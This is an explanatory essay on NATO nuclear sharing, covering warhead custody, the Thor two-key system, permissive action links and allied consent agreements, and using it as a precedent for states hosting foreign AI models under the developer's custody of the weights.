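# NATO nuclear sharing and dual-key custody as a precedent for AI models hosted abroad

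## The basic terms of nuclear sharing and hosted AI

Nuclear sharing is the practice by which the United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in allied European countries and trains some of those countries' air forces to drop them in a war. The bombs belong to the United States and US personnel hold them. No allied pilot can use one until the US president has authorised it. The arrangement dates from the 1950s and is still in force, and about 100 bombs are in Europe today. In a February 2022 factsheet, NATO describes it as sharing a deterrence mission and the political responsibility that goes with it, not as sharing weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, also warn that people often misunderstand the phrase to mean that one country simply hands its weapons, or the authority to launch them, to another.

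A similar problem has now come up with artificial intelligence. A handful of firms, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable models, and many governments want reliable access to such models but cannot build their own. The leader (the state that has the capability others want) could place its models in data centres on a host's territory while its own firm or government keeps custody of them. The United States did something similar with its warheads, and there are some seventy years of experience with that arrangement.

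### Why allies wanted a part, and why they could not have warheads

The military reason was a shortage of soldiers, since the Western powers had largely disbanded their armies after 1945 and the Soviet Union had not. By the 1950s, according to Chatham House, a London research institute, Washington had concluded that only nuclear weapons stationed across Western Europe could offset the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. The first weapons arrived in September 1954. The talks inside NATO became urgent after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Two months later the alliance's heads of government announced, in NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1957), that they would set up stocks of nuclear warheads "readily available for the defence of the Alliance in case of need". They complained that Soviet leaders expected every other European country to rely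 on pre-atomic arms while Soviet forces received missiles.

Another concern was which country would build a bomb next. Britain had one by 1952, and France had begun its own programme. In *Nuclear Sharing and NATO as a 'Nuclear Alliance'*, Mattelaer argues that Washington conceived of sharing as a way to stop the list growing, since an ally with a part in the American deterrent would have less need of its own arsenal. Mattelaer adds that sharing binds the allies politically and gives NATO options short of all-out retaliation. This is a defence of the policy written in 2021, so some of it may be hindsight. Records collected in the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* show that the West German and Italian governments did not object to American weapons on their soil or ask when or how the United States might use them. These two hosts, at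 least, seem to have accepted an American offer more than they pressed for a share.

US law ruled out the simplest arrangement, giving the allies warheads, and it also restricted custody at home. In 1946 Congress gave custody of all atomic weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces could have them only if the president directed it. The Pentagon did not gain full custody of the weapons at its own storage sites until 1959, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). According to the same history, in January 1969 National Guard crews manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States but could not have custody of the nuclear warheads for their Nike Hercules missiles, because guardsmen were not employees of the Department of Defense. A separate detachment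 at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead, so the guardsmen worked under much the same rule as allied crews in Europe.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it unlawful for anyone to transfer, acquire, possess or export an atomic weapon, except under a section that let the president direct deliveries to the Department of Defense. That section did not mention allies, so foreign governments had no exemption. The United States could still share much with them short of a warhead. In an agreement printed in the UK Treaty Series (1956), it promised to give NATO the atomic information it judged necessary for defence planning and for training personnel. The U.S. Code's *Military Application of Atomic Energy* also lets the president transfer certain non-nuclear parts of weapons systems to improve another nation's training and readiness, if they do not contribute significantly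 to that nation's ability to design or build a bomb.

### American warheads on allied launchers

The solution was to split the weapon system between two owners. The United States kept the warhead, and the ally owned and manned the aircraft or missile that would carry it. Bilateral agreements set out where the warheads would be stored and how the crews would train.

The US–British missile agreement of February 1958 illustrates all of this. The United States supplied intermediate-range missiles and trained the British crews who manned them. Britain provided the sites and was to take ownership of the missiles once it could operate them. The warheads remained in "full United States ownership, custody and control". The two governments were to decide jointly on any launch. This was an early dual-key arrangement, in which use requires separate acts by the leader and the host, so either can block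 it.

Kristensen and colleagues describe the agreements that govern the bombs in Europe today as layered. An atomic cooperation agreement covers the exchange of information. An atomic stockpile agreement covers how the weapons enter the country, who stores and secures them, and how the United States would release them. (Release here means the president's authorisation to use a nuclear weapon.) Below the stockpile agreement, a technical agreement between the two countries' military services sets out the detailed procedures. The contents of these technical agreements are highly classified, but some of their code names have leaked, including Pine Cone for Belgium and Toy Chest for the Netherlands.

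A host could demand little under these terms. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements* reviewed the stockpile agreements in February 1961. It found that a typical agreement made custody an American responsibility but did not explain how the United States would exercise control. Nor did the agreement oblige the United States to turn the weapons over at any particular time. It described only what would follow once the "appropriate authority" had released them. The ally had launchers, trained crews and a procedure, but it had to trust the United States to release the weapons.

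The diplomats were right to treat custody and control separately. Custody means physically possessing and guarding a weapon, with the power to deny others access to it. Control is the ability to decide whether anyone uses it. For example, a sergeant guarding the vault has a part in custody but no control, while a government may hold a veto over a weapon that its own soldiers are not allowed to touch. Majnemer, in *A Nuclear Veto?*, divides control further into positive control, the power to bring about use, and negative control, the power to prevent it. Only the United States has positive control over its bombs in Europe, and it reinforces that control with coded locks inside the weapons. The extent of the hosts' negative control is harder to determine and depends partly on who would fly the aircraft.

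### Sharing, stationing and the present numbers

In the strict sense, sharing means that the host's own forces would deliver the weapon. Stationing means that only US forces would, and the host contributes the ground it sits on. Officials and journalists often say "nuclear sharing" for both. Italy has one base of each kind, as the 2023 estimates by Kristensen and colleagues show:

| Base | Host | Estimated bombs | Who would deliver them |
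|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian aircraft |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch aircraft |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German aircraft |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian aircraft |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | US aircraft |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | US aircraft |

In total, 40 to 60 bombs are for allied aircraft and another 40 to 60 are for American ones, so only about half of the weapons in Europe are shared in the strict sense. Incirlik is unusual because Turkey does not let the United States base strike aircraft there permanently. In a crisis, American crews would have to fly in and collect the bombs, or ship them somewhere else first.

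These numbers are small by Cold War standards. At the peak in 1971, the United States had about 7,300 nuclear weapons in Europe, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. They included missile warheads and artillery shells as well as bombs. In 1991 and 1992 the United States began to withdraw all its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons, which left about 700 bombs. There were 480 by 2000 and about 180 around 2007. For 2026, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running tally by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), estimates 100 to 120 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly the United Kingdom. Governments keep the true figures secret, so all of these are outside estimates.

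It is unclear whether there are American nuclear bombs in Britain at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk that is home to an American fighter wing. The United States withdrew its last bombs from the base around 2007 and is now preparing it to take them again. Satellite images show work on a security perimeter around 22 aircraft shelters with underground vaults, according to *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (McDowall and Kristensen, 2026). According to press reports, two transport flights brought bombs to the base in July 2025, but McDowall and Kristensen are not sure they did. US Air Force budget papers describe the base as lacking the physical security that nuclear weapons require, and the schedule for the new perimeter runs to October 2029. Any bombs at Lakenheath would be for American jets, which makes this a case of stationing. Britain is also buying 12 F-35A aircraft for another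 base, RAF Marham, to join the sharing mission with its own pilots. It would be an unusual participant because it already has nuclear weapons.

### Three ways to give another state an AI capability

A leader in AI has to guard the file that stores its model. A model that answers questions or writes software consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer produces through slow and expensive training. Running the finished model is a separate step that costs much less. An operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips. The computer converts a user's request into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces the reply one fragment at a time, using the weights again for each fragment. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can do this without the developer's help or knowledge.

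Model weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A developer that gives away weights still has them but has no sure way to find out how many further copies exist, whereas a state that gave away a warhead would have one fewer and would know where it had gone.

Access through an API (application programming interface) is the most common way to use a model in another country, and it gives the host the least control. The host's ministries and companies send requests over the internet to the provider's computers, which may be on another continent, and receive answers. The provider holds the weights and can end the service by closing an account, and the leader's government can order it to do so. The host can stop using the service but cannot keep it running on its own.

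Under hosted deployment, the model runs in a data centre inside the host country, while the leader's firm or government keeps control of the weights. Requests and the data in them can stay within the host's borders, and the service need not depend on a cable to another continent. Either side can stop the service. The provider can shut the model down or withhold the credentials it needs to start, and the leader's government can act through the provider. The host can cut the power or send police into the building. But seizing the machines might not give the host a working model, because the provider may have encrypted the weights. How well that encryption would hold up against a determined host is an important technical question.

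Weight transfer means giving the host a usable copy of the model's weights, which the host then controls and can run when it chooses. The supplier can refuse updates, repairs or new chips, and the model will fall behind its successors, but nobody outside the host country can switch off the host's copy. A developer that publishes its weights on the internet makes this transfer to every country at once.

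Each of these has a rough nuclear counterpart. API access is like the protection an ally gets from missiles in North Dakota, with no weapons on its own soil. Hosted deployment is like the bombs at Aviano or Büchel. Weight transfer is like handing over the weapons themselves, which Congress forbade in 1954. The comparison works well enough for custody and less well for use. A bomb deters while it sits in a vault, and every government involved hopes never to use it. But an AI model is useful only while it runs, so a host would need the leader to permit its use, or at least not block it, every day.

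The phrase "sovereign AI" tends to obscure these differences. It broadly means a country's ability to develop or run AI on its own terms, but governments and vendors apply it to very different things, including owning a model and hosting one. The United Arab Emirates has examples of both. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained a family of models called Falcon and published the weights, so the country has models that no foreign supplier can take away. In May 2025 the American company OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, as part of a programme to help governments build "sovereign" AI capability. The country gains a site for computing from that project, but OpenAI still owns its models.

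Nuclear sharing is a possible precedent for hosting AI models abroad. A host gives up land, electricity and some freedom to choose other suppliers, and it will want to know what it can count on in return, especially when its relations with the leader are bad. The leader will want to be sure the weights do not become the host's property. The question is whether the host can gain something dependable while the leader keeps custody.

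## How the United States kept custody of warheads on allied bases

The stockpile agreements did not specify how American custody would work at an air base or missile site. In November 1957 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, proposed that American personnel hold and maintain the warheads. The host country would build the storage sites, house the Americans and guard the outside of each site against enemy troops and saboteurs.

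The military also needed a working definition of custody. The U.S. Department of Defense took it to mean that anyone without authorisation would need "an act of force" to obtain a weapon or information about it, but nobody specified how much force. The term had no basis in the Atomic Energy Act, which refers to possessing and transferring weapons but never mentions custody. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles seems to have introduced it in December 1957, when he offered the warheads to NATO.

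Each site had host troops on the outside and an American detachment on the inside. This was a sensible way to stop a Soviet raid, but it gave less protection against the host country, because the troops the Americans might one day have to resist also controlled the gate.

### From the storage bunker to the launcher

American custody was firmest over weapons that took hours to prepare. One was the Honest John, a short-range rocket assigned to allied artillery units, whose warhead was stored separately in peacetime. If war seemed close, the US commander in Europe could allow the crews to attach, or "mate", the warhead to the rocket. An American custodian then kept back a part that the warhead needed to explode. In older designs this was the nuclear capsule, a removable core. Newer weapons had the core sealed inside, so the custodian held a removable arming plug instead. The part went back in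 once the custodian had verified the order to fire.

Air defence left too little time for these steps, so some Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles had to stand on their launchers with warheads attached. The Americans controlled the firing console and kept the arming plug and the igniters for the rocket motor, so an ally who seized one of these missiles would have had an unarmed warhead and a motor that would not ignite.

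Strike aircraft could take hours to launch. In March 1961 General Lauris Norstad, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, heard the launch times on a visit to a Dutch base. According to *General Norstad's Visit to Volkel Air Force Base, The Netherlands* (1961), one squadron needed five and a half hours to launch 18 aircraft without warning, while a conventional squadron needed three and a quarter hours. Censors removed the description of the first squadron, but the contrast suggests that it had a nuclear role.

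Norstad had already authorised allies he considered capable to keep two aircraft per squadron on quick-reaction alert, ready to go within 15 minutes. The bombs had to be loaded beforehand to meet that deadline.

The table follows the U.S. Department of Defense's descriptions from 1960. American possession became thinner as the weapons came closer to readiness.

| Weapon | Position of the warhead in peacetime | What the American custodian held |
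|---|---|---|
| Honest John and Corporal missiles, 8-inch shells | In storage | The whole warhead, and after mating the capsule or arming plug |
| Nike Hercules | On some missiles, already on their launchers | Arming plug, motor igniters and firing console |
| Thor and Jupiter | On the missile | One of two keys |
| Alert strike aircraft | On or in a few parked aircraft | Control of the bomb until release |

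### The two keys of the Thor missile

The Thor was an American missile that could reach the western Soviet Union from eastern England. The Royal Air Force manned 60 of them. The first warheads arrived in Britain in October 1958, crews began fitting them to the missiles in 1959, and the last warheads left in 1963.

A Thor missile was stored on its side in a shelter. To prepare it for launch, the crew rolled back the shelter, raised the missile and pumped in fuel and liquid oxygen, which took about a quarter of an hour. The American detachment took part in some of these steps, so a crew could hardly have prepared a launch without its knowledge. Two officers then had to use their keys in the launch control panel. The British officer's key began the launch sequence, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. The two-key system implemented the two governments' promise to make the decision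 jointly.

The Americans could have kept back an arming plug, as they did with the Honest John. Defense officials decided against it because fitting the plug would have delayed the launch too much and might have made the system less safe. Once the warhead was on the missile, American custody depended on the agreement with Britain and on one officer with a key. The U.S. Department of Defense's historians later called this a "thin thread".

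The second key was safe mainly because Britain and the United States had good relations. No strong physical barrier protected it. British personnel ran the missile and guarded the base, so a British government that decided to fire alone would have had to overpower only a few Americans. Defense officials did not claim otherwise. They argued that part of the safeguard was that a host would have to use force and break an international agreement. Britain also had little reason to try, since it already had its own bombs and the aircraft to carry them, and a raid on the American detachment would have wrecked the alliance on which its defense depended.

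James Ramey was executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, he argued that a US-owned warhead on a foreign-owned missile was in joint custody at most. He also raised the possibility that officers in a host country might stage a coup and take the American key. He proposed guarding the warheads with soldiers from every NATO country and an American force large enough to protect them, so that no single host could overpower the guard.

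Ramey also complained about how the public had learned of the arrangement. The Pentagon still classified the two-key system as secret in 1960, although reporters had toured a Thor base and published photographs of it. One showed an American major with his key in front of the launch panel.

Defense officials conceded that two keys gave the two countries joint control of the missile. They maintained that the United States still had full possession of the warhead because its officer could prevent the launch. This argument is unconvincing because the power to refuse a launch, called negative control, is weak evidence of who possesses a warhead that sits on another country's missile, behind that country's guards.

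### Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, and armed aircraft on the runway

The Jupiter, a missile of similar range, used the same two-key method. The United States placed Jupiters in Italy from 1960 and in Turkey from October 1961, and withdrew them in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The two-key control was no weaker than in Britain, but the hosts had no nuclear weapons of their own, and congressional critics trusted their politics less. In May 1960 Turkish officers overthrew their government. Norstad met the new rulers that August and thought well of them, but the coup showed that the government in control of a base might not be the one that had signed the agreement.

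In June 1960 Ramey drafted a change to the law to reduce the chance that "trigger happy" officers would take over a missile base and start a war. It would have let the president share possession of warheads with Britain or with a multinational NATO force, but not with any single host country on the continent.

Armed aircraft raised a harder problem, because an aircraft can leave. Early in 1960 the Eisenhower administration wanted to supply Britain with the Genie, a nuclear rocket for shooting down bombers. British fighters would have carried it on alert and could have taken off with it before an enemy had fired a shot. At a closed hearing on 2 February, the committee's members and the administration disagreed about when American custody would end:

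- Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, came to the view that it ended when ground crews loaded the weapon onto an allied aircraft.
- Representative Chet Holifield thought a guarded aircraft on the ground was almost equivalent to a guarded bunker. Custody ended, in his view, when the wheels left the runway, and the president had no power to allow that before hostilities began.
- The State and Defense Departments held that custody continued even in the air, provided that the pilot followed strict rules on when to engage.

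If "custody" means denying others access, Holifield's position seems the most natural reading of the word. An American on the ground cannot take a weapon back from a pilot at 30,000 feet, and rules of engagement cannot stop a pilot who disobeys them. But under his reading, the guard on the runway was still sufficient. According to a January 1960 legal memorandum among Ramey's papers, the Pentagon had not yet written the procedures for keeping custody of a weapon after it was loaded.

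The Genie plan ran out of money that summer. The plan to arm allied strike aircraft with nuclear bombs went ahead under a stricter rule, which barred aircraft from flying with a nuclear weapon until it had been released for use.

### The committee's tour and the doubts at the State Department

In November and December 1960, Holifield and four other members of the Joint Committee inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. According to a State Department summary of their report, they regarded American custody as "fictional" and thought the alert arrangements amounted to joint possession. They wanted Congress to debate the matter openly and amend the law if the arrangements were to continue.

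Their legal complaint was partly about broken promises. Defense officials had assured Congress in 1958 that the nuclear parts of a weapon would stay separate from the aircraft or missile. Norstad decided in January 1960 to put complete weapons aboard allied aircraft and missiles on alert. The new procedures took effect in July, and the committee said nobody had told it in time.

They also found practical faults, such as a Jupiter site in Italy that was vulnerable to sabotage. The members wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever escort the host provided, and American vehicles to remove warheads in an emergency. They opposed building five sites in Turkey for 15 Jupiter missiles and preferred to rely on submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Above all, they recommended a lock inside every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

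Holifield gave a blunter account at a closed hearing two years later. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Meeting No. 87-2-40* (1962), he called what the members had seen "token custody" and said that for practical purposes the weapons had passed to friendly nations. He worried about sabotage, espionage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in countries with unstable governments. Gunmen had recently put several bullets through President de Gaulle's car, and Holifield doubted that France would remain stable without de Gaulle.

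The committee was not neutral, because it wanted more say over nuclear policy. According to the State Department's summary, many of its members had found what they hoped to find. Other officials were less alarmed. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked a military task force to study ways of tightening control. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum to the president, reported the task force's view that the safeguards against accidents and "unfriendly" seizure were adequate. By September 1962, Holifield himself acknowledged that the security of the weapons had greatly improved.

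But the committee's main point did not depend on its impressions. The Pentagon's own description of the Thor shows a complete weapon on a foreign missile, with one American key preventing its use. Such an arrangement can be adequate against a raid, but it is hard to describe as exclusive American possession.

In March 1960 the United States assured the Soviet government that custody of NATO's atomic warheads remained "exclusively" American. The U.S. State Department admitted in a February 1961 memorandum that it had not seen the detailed custody arrangements at the time. It had tried to send an official to inspect typical sites in the summer of 1960, but he got only as far as Paris, where Norstad objected. Raymond Thurston, the political adviser at Norstad's headquarters, argued that such a visit might puzzle or worry the allies. A State Department official replied that the allies were unlikely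 to think the subject was outside the department's responsibilities.

The Pentagon sent the texts on 30 January 1961, ten months after the assurance to Moscow. Even then, the diplomats could not judge them properly because, according to the memorandum, mated weapons had become so complicated that nobody could assess a custody arrangement without seeing the setup. Meanwhile, the Pentagon proposed that military commanders alone should control custody overseas. The memorandum recommended that the president give the State Department the power to supervise and visit the sites, since the military could be expected to press constantly to trade custody for readiness.

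### What Eisenhower wanted to give the allies

Some of the looseness in custody suited President Eisenhower. In mid-1959 he and Norstad discussed French demands for nuclear weapons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he said the United States was willing to give allies control of the weapons "to all intents and purposes" and would keep only titular possession. His son John took the notes, so these may not be the president's exact words. Norstad agreed but warned that actually giving weapons away would cause trouble around the world.

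In August 1960, according to a second *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Eisenhower complained that the United States treated its allies as inferiors. He called the Atomic Energy Act a "terrible" law that had damaged relations with them. Norstad proposed to put the weapons at the disposal of NATO as a whole. The United States could keep custody, alone or jointly, while a NATO authority would decide on their use. Eisenhower thought a command at or above a certain level might hold that control, and he asked his staff to study the idea.

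His impatience had support in official policy. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a national security paper from 1959 shows that the policy already allowed for the possibility of giving selected allies information, materials or even weapons, if the president found it in the country's interest. Officials had yet to settle the arrangements for controlling them.

There is good evidence that Eisenhower wanted the allies to have effective control in wartime, but it does not show that he had already given it to them. His administration never obtained a change in the law, and in December 1960 it told the committee that a statute on joint possession would limit American freedom of action. Eisenhower spoke privately of titular possession, while his officials insisted in public and to Congress that the United States had actual possession. The administration could maintain both positions because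 no law defined custody and the difference would matter only if an ally tried to use a weapon without permission.

### The coded lock and Kennedy's order

Harold Agnew, a physicist on the 1960 tour, suggested putting an electronic device inside the weapon, with a master control in American hands. The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories quickly began work on it and produced the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right number.

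Kennedy wanted tighter control from the start, and in May 1961 he stopped sending additional weapons for allied forces. The National Security Archive, which has published many of these records, says that he and his adviser McGeorge Bundy kept the halt in place until plans for the locks, called permissive action links (PALs), were under way. In April 1962 he allowed deliveries to resume and ordered urgent work on PALs.

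His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, then reviewed the choices. Wiesner's memorandum, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), lists four things that a lock might be for, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

1. It could stop a single mentally disturbed person from setting off a weapon.
2. It could satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control.
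3. It could prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. It could make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first aim at least in part, and that the new equipment would strengthen them, probably decisively. He left the legal question to others. He expected the lock to deter unauthorised use by the troops who held the weapons. The lock could not meet the fourth aim, because a captor with time to work on the weapon might bypass it. Preventing that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

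Wiesner wanted to move fast, so the first locks would be of several kinds. Most bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Some bombs could not take one yet, so technicians would cover the socket for the arming plug with a mechanical combination lock. Arming plugs for these bombs and for short-range missiles would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. The plan left out the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire, because it had too little room for the hardware and might be used very close to the front.

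On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy chose the widest option and committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. This would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. A narrower programme, limited to the weapons that worried people most, would have cost about $3 million. It would have fitted locks by June 1963 to the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey and to the bombs for allied alert aircraft, by then four per squadron. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority for resources.

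The committee had asked for locks, but not for this many, and it saw no need for them on American ships, where no ally could reach the weapons. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had a more serious objection. If the codes were kept at a distant headquarters and a Soviet strike destroyed it, American troops could be left with weapons that would not work. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that if the government rushed in an unsuitable device, "We can be disarmed, in effect." Communications were poor enough to make this a real danger. Holifield recalled one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters in Paris.

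The weapons' security and readiness depended on who held the unlocking code. Wiesner's memorandum explained that officials could keep the code at any level of command, and could even give it to the American custodian at the site. Giving it to the custodian would make the weapons as ready to use as they had been without locks, but a host that captured the custodian might also get the code. Keeping it at a higher headquarters gave better protection but made every launch depend on a message getting through. Commanders could also use different codes for different weapons, or split a code between two people so that neither could unlock a weapon alone.

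### What the lock prevented, and what it only delayed

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents quick unauthorised use. An allied pilot who took off with an American bomb, or a colonel who captured an alert aircraft, would have a weapon that could not produce a nuclear explosion without the code. That code could be held in another country, and the weapon's custodian might not know it, whereas the key a mutineer needed for a Thor missile was held by an officer in the same building.

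The permissive action link (PAL), the lock on the weapon, offers much less protection once a captor has had the weapon for weeks. Skilled engineers might bypass the lock, or take the weapon apart and recover its nuclear material. Guards and walls are still necessary because the PAL only gives the United States time to recover or destroy the bomb. A state that seized encrypted model weights would also have unlimited time to work on them, although the technical obstacles would be different.

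The lock doesn't stop a host country from blocking access to the weapon, either. It controls use, but custody also includes being able to reach the weapon and bring it back to the United States.

Permissive action links (PALs), which locked a warhead until a code was entered, made a closer form of sharing easier to defend. Before PALs, the safest way to prevent an ally from using a warhead was to keep all or an essential part of it away from the launcher, but putting the two together took time that alert forces did not have. With a PAL, the complete weapon could stay on an allied aircraft while the code needed to arm it was held elsewhere. In October 1962 Kennedy lifted part of an earlier restriction and permitted the loading of weapons on NATO alert aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, whose account is still partly secret. The first locks under the new programme were still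 months from completion, so for a while he accepted the risk without the full safeguard.

Later PALs fixed some of these weaknesses. They use longer codes and shut the weapon down after a limited number of wrong entries, so a captor cannot unlock it by trying every combination. Custodians can also disable some weapons, without a nuclear explosion, if a base is about to be captured.

Around 1990, the US Air Force also began putting its bombs in Europe into underground vaults, which are still in use. Each vault is a steel and concrete chamber in the floor of a hardened aircraft shelter and can hold up to four bombs. To load an aircraft, American personnel unlock the vault and a lift raises the bombs to floor level. The bombs travel a shorter distance than they did when convoys carried them in the open from separate storage sites. At a base such as Volkel, an American bomb can lie a few metres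 below a Dutch aircraft, but the pilot would need the Americans to open the vault and hand over the bomb, and would still need the code to arm it.

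## Who had to agree before a shared weapon could be used

An allied pilot would receive an armed bomb only after a long exchange of messages between soldiers and governments. NATO rehearsed that exchange for decades, but its members never settled who had the right to refuse. Drawing on declassified records, Michaels (2022) argues in *No Annihilation Without Representation* that they deliberately kept the procedure vague because a precise one would have exposed their disagreements.

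### From the request to the aircrew

In the later Cold War, the expected sequence was roughly this:

1. A front-line commander who was losing ground would pass a request up to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who was always an American general. The government of a country under attack could also ask, or the United States could propose using a weapon itself.
2. The request would go to every member government and to the allies' representatives at NATO headquarters. They would give their views, and the secretary general would pass these to the country that owned the weapon, the United States or Britain.
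3. For an American weapon, the president would decide. If the answer was yes, the president would release the weapon to the supreme commander and inform the allies.
4. American custodians would unlock the weapon and hand it to the allied crew, who would then have full control of it until they dropped it. The crew would still need their own government's permission to fly.

General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in 1982, told a US Senate committee that he would send two messages before requesting permission to use nuclear weapons. The first would get politicians thinking about giving permission, and the second would warn them that a request was coming. These warnings were useful because communications were slow. Chatham House cites a public estimate of 24 hours for the whole sequence, though newer technology has probably shortened it.

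Consultation could also start later than this order suggests. In 1969 American officials noted that they had no obligation to tell the allies about a request until Washington had tentatively decided to grant it.

It was also unclear whether releasing a weapon meant deciding to use it. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, told him in July 1962 that these were separate decisions and that nobody had officially defined how the allies would decide on use. Norstad thought that once the president had released the weapons, the North Atlantic Council, in which every member government has a seat, would make the final decision. He later hinted that he would have spoken to the governments most concerned instead. During a 1966 exercise, his successor, Lemnitzer, said that he put requests for release on the secretary general's desk.

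Exercises tested how fast an order to use nuclear weapons could travel, but they were poor evidence of whether governments would have agreed to it, because officers or junior officials usually played the ministers. One participant in a 1968 exercise noticed how hard staff officers worked to make the military situation sound desperate enough for politicians to approve. In the Able Archer 83 exercise of November 1983, the political authorities took no part.

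### The power to start and the power to stop

The physical position was simpler than the politics. Let P mean that the president releases the weapon, and H that the host government consents to its use. For a weapon that the host's own forces would deliver, use requires both:

P ∧ H

For a weapon on the host's soil that American forces would deliver, use physically requires only P, whatever the United States has promised.

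| President releases (P) | Host consents (H) | Host's forces deliver | US forces deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Use possible | Use possible |
| Yes | No | Blocked | Use possible |
| No | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| No | No | Blocked | Blocked |

The host's approval alone is never enough. The two kinds of weapon differ only when the president approves their use and the host refuses. In that case, the Italian pilots at Ghedi would not fly, but American pilots at Aviano could take off with American bombs over Rome's objections unless Italy physically blocked them.

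Mattelaer describes the shared bombs as having a dual key, but the host country has no physical key like the one a British officer held for the Thor missile. An Italian government today would withhold its consent by ordering its pilots not to fly.

Neither formula includes consultation. A consulted ally may persuade the president to change P, but its objection has no effect of its own. A promise of joint decision is stronger because a president who ignored it would break an agreement, but American crews could still carry out the order. Countries hosting weapons that American crews would deliver therefore had good reason to want a promise in writing.

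### What the bilateral agreements promised

Britain obtained some of the clearest terms. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), which contains the Thor missile agreement, made any launch "a matter for joint decision" by the British and American governments. They would decide based on the circumstances at the time and take into account Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the clause on collective defence. Article 5 lets each ally take "such action as it deems necessary", so neither government had to approve a launch even if the Soviet Union had attacked. The agreement was to last at least five years, after which either side could end it with six months' notice. Britain could therefore have had the missiles removed, but not quickly enough to matter in a crisis.

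The Thor agreement did not cover American bombers at British bases. Members of Parliament complained that the existing understandings on consultation were vague, and in June 1958 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and Eisenhower concluded a more detailed agreement, the Murphy–Dean Agreement. It set out the procedure for using American nuclear forces based in Britain and British forces equipped with American warheads, according to *A Matter of Joint Decision* (Jones, 2024). Later leaders updated and reaffirmed it. According to an American summary from 1961, the president and prime minister would reach a joint decision "by speaking personally with each other".

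In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson and Prime Minister Harold Wilson widened the understanding to include NATO-assigned forces in British territorial waters, including those around Bermuda. It also covered American weapons stored in Britain for Dutch anti-submarine aircraft. Using those weapons would presumably have needed the consent of three governments. American officials noted that the promise of a joint decision did not extend to their NATO forces elsewhere.

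Italy wanted the same right over every American nuclear weapon on its territory. Washington first offered a vague reference to NATO procedures, which the Italians refused. The text they obtained in January 1962, which Majnemer reprints, allowed the United States to use the weapons "only in agreement with" both governments. The next sentence, on circumstances and Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, closely follows the Thor agreement. Only the Jupiter missiles had a second physical key, and they left Italy the following year. For weapons in American hands, Italy had a promise that its agreement would be required, but it could enforce that promise only by obstructing American forces.

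Canadians debated the question publicly. Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, reassured voters in January 1963 that if an American finger was on the trigger, "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". As prime minister he obtained an agreement that both governments would authorise use, with prior consultation "where practical". The Canadian military had objected that the weapons were for shooting down bombers already overhead, which left no time for two governments to confer. A further exchange of notes in 1965 met this objection by listing emergencies, including a Soviet attack on another NATO member, in which the commander of North American air defence could act without Canadian approval. That approval would therefore probably not have been required in the war that everyone was planning for.

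West Germany obtained less than Italy. In 1967 it asked for immediate notice of any request to use nuclear weapons selectively from or on German soil, and for joint consultations before release. It received a limited consultation agreement in 1968 and later asked President Nixon for further reassurance. The West Germans had mixed feelings about a stronger right. They did not want other countries to decide on nuclear explosions in Germany without them, but they feared that slow deliberations would let the fighting spread deeper into the country and cause more destruction. Under a separate British promise from 1971, the prime minister had to consult the German chancellor before releasing British weapons stored in Germany, but did not need the chancellor's agreement.

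Most of these understandings were secret. *Consultation is Presidential Business* (Burr, 2005) collects records of them from 1950 to 1974, and several agreements with other hosts are still classified. Washington also promised to consult only some governments. A National Security Archive collection (2020) includes a Kennedy-era document about which governments Washington had to consult, and covers deployments in countries whose governments Washington believed it did not need to consult.

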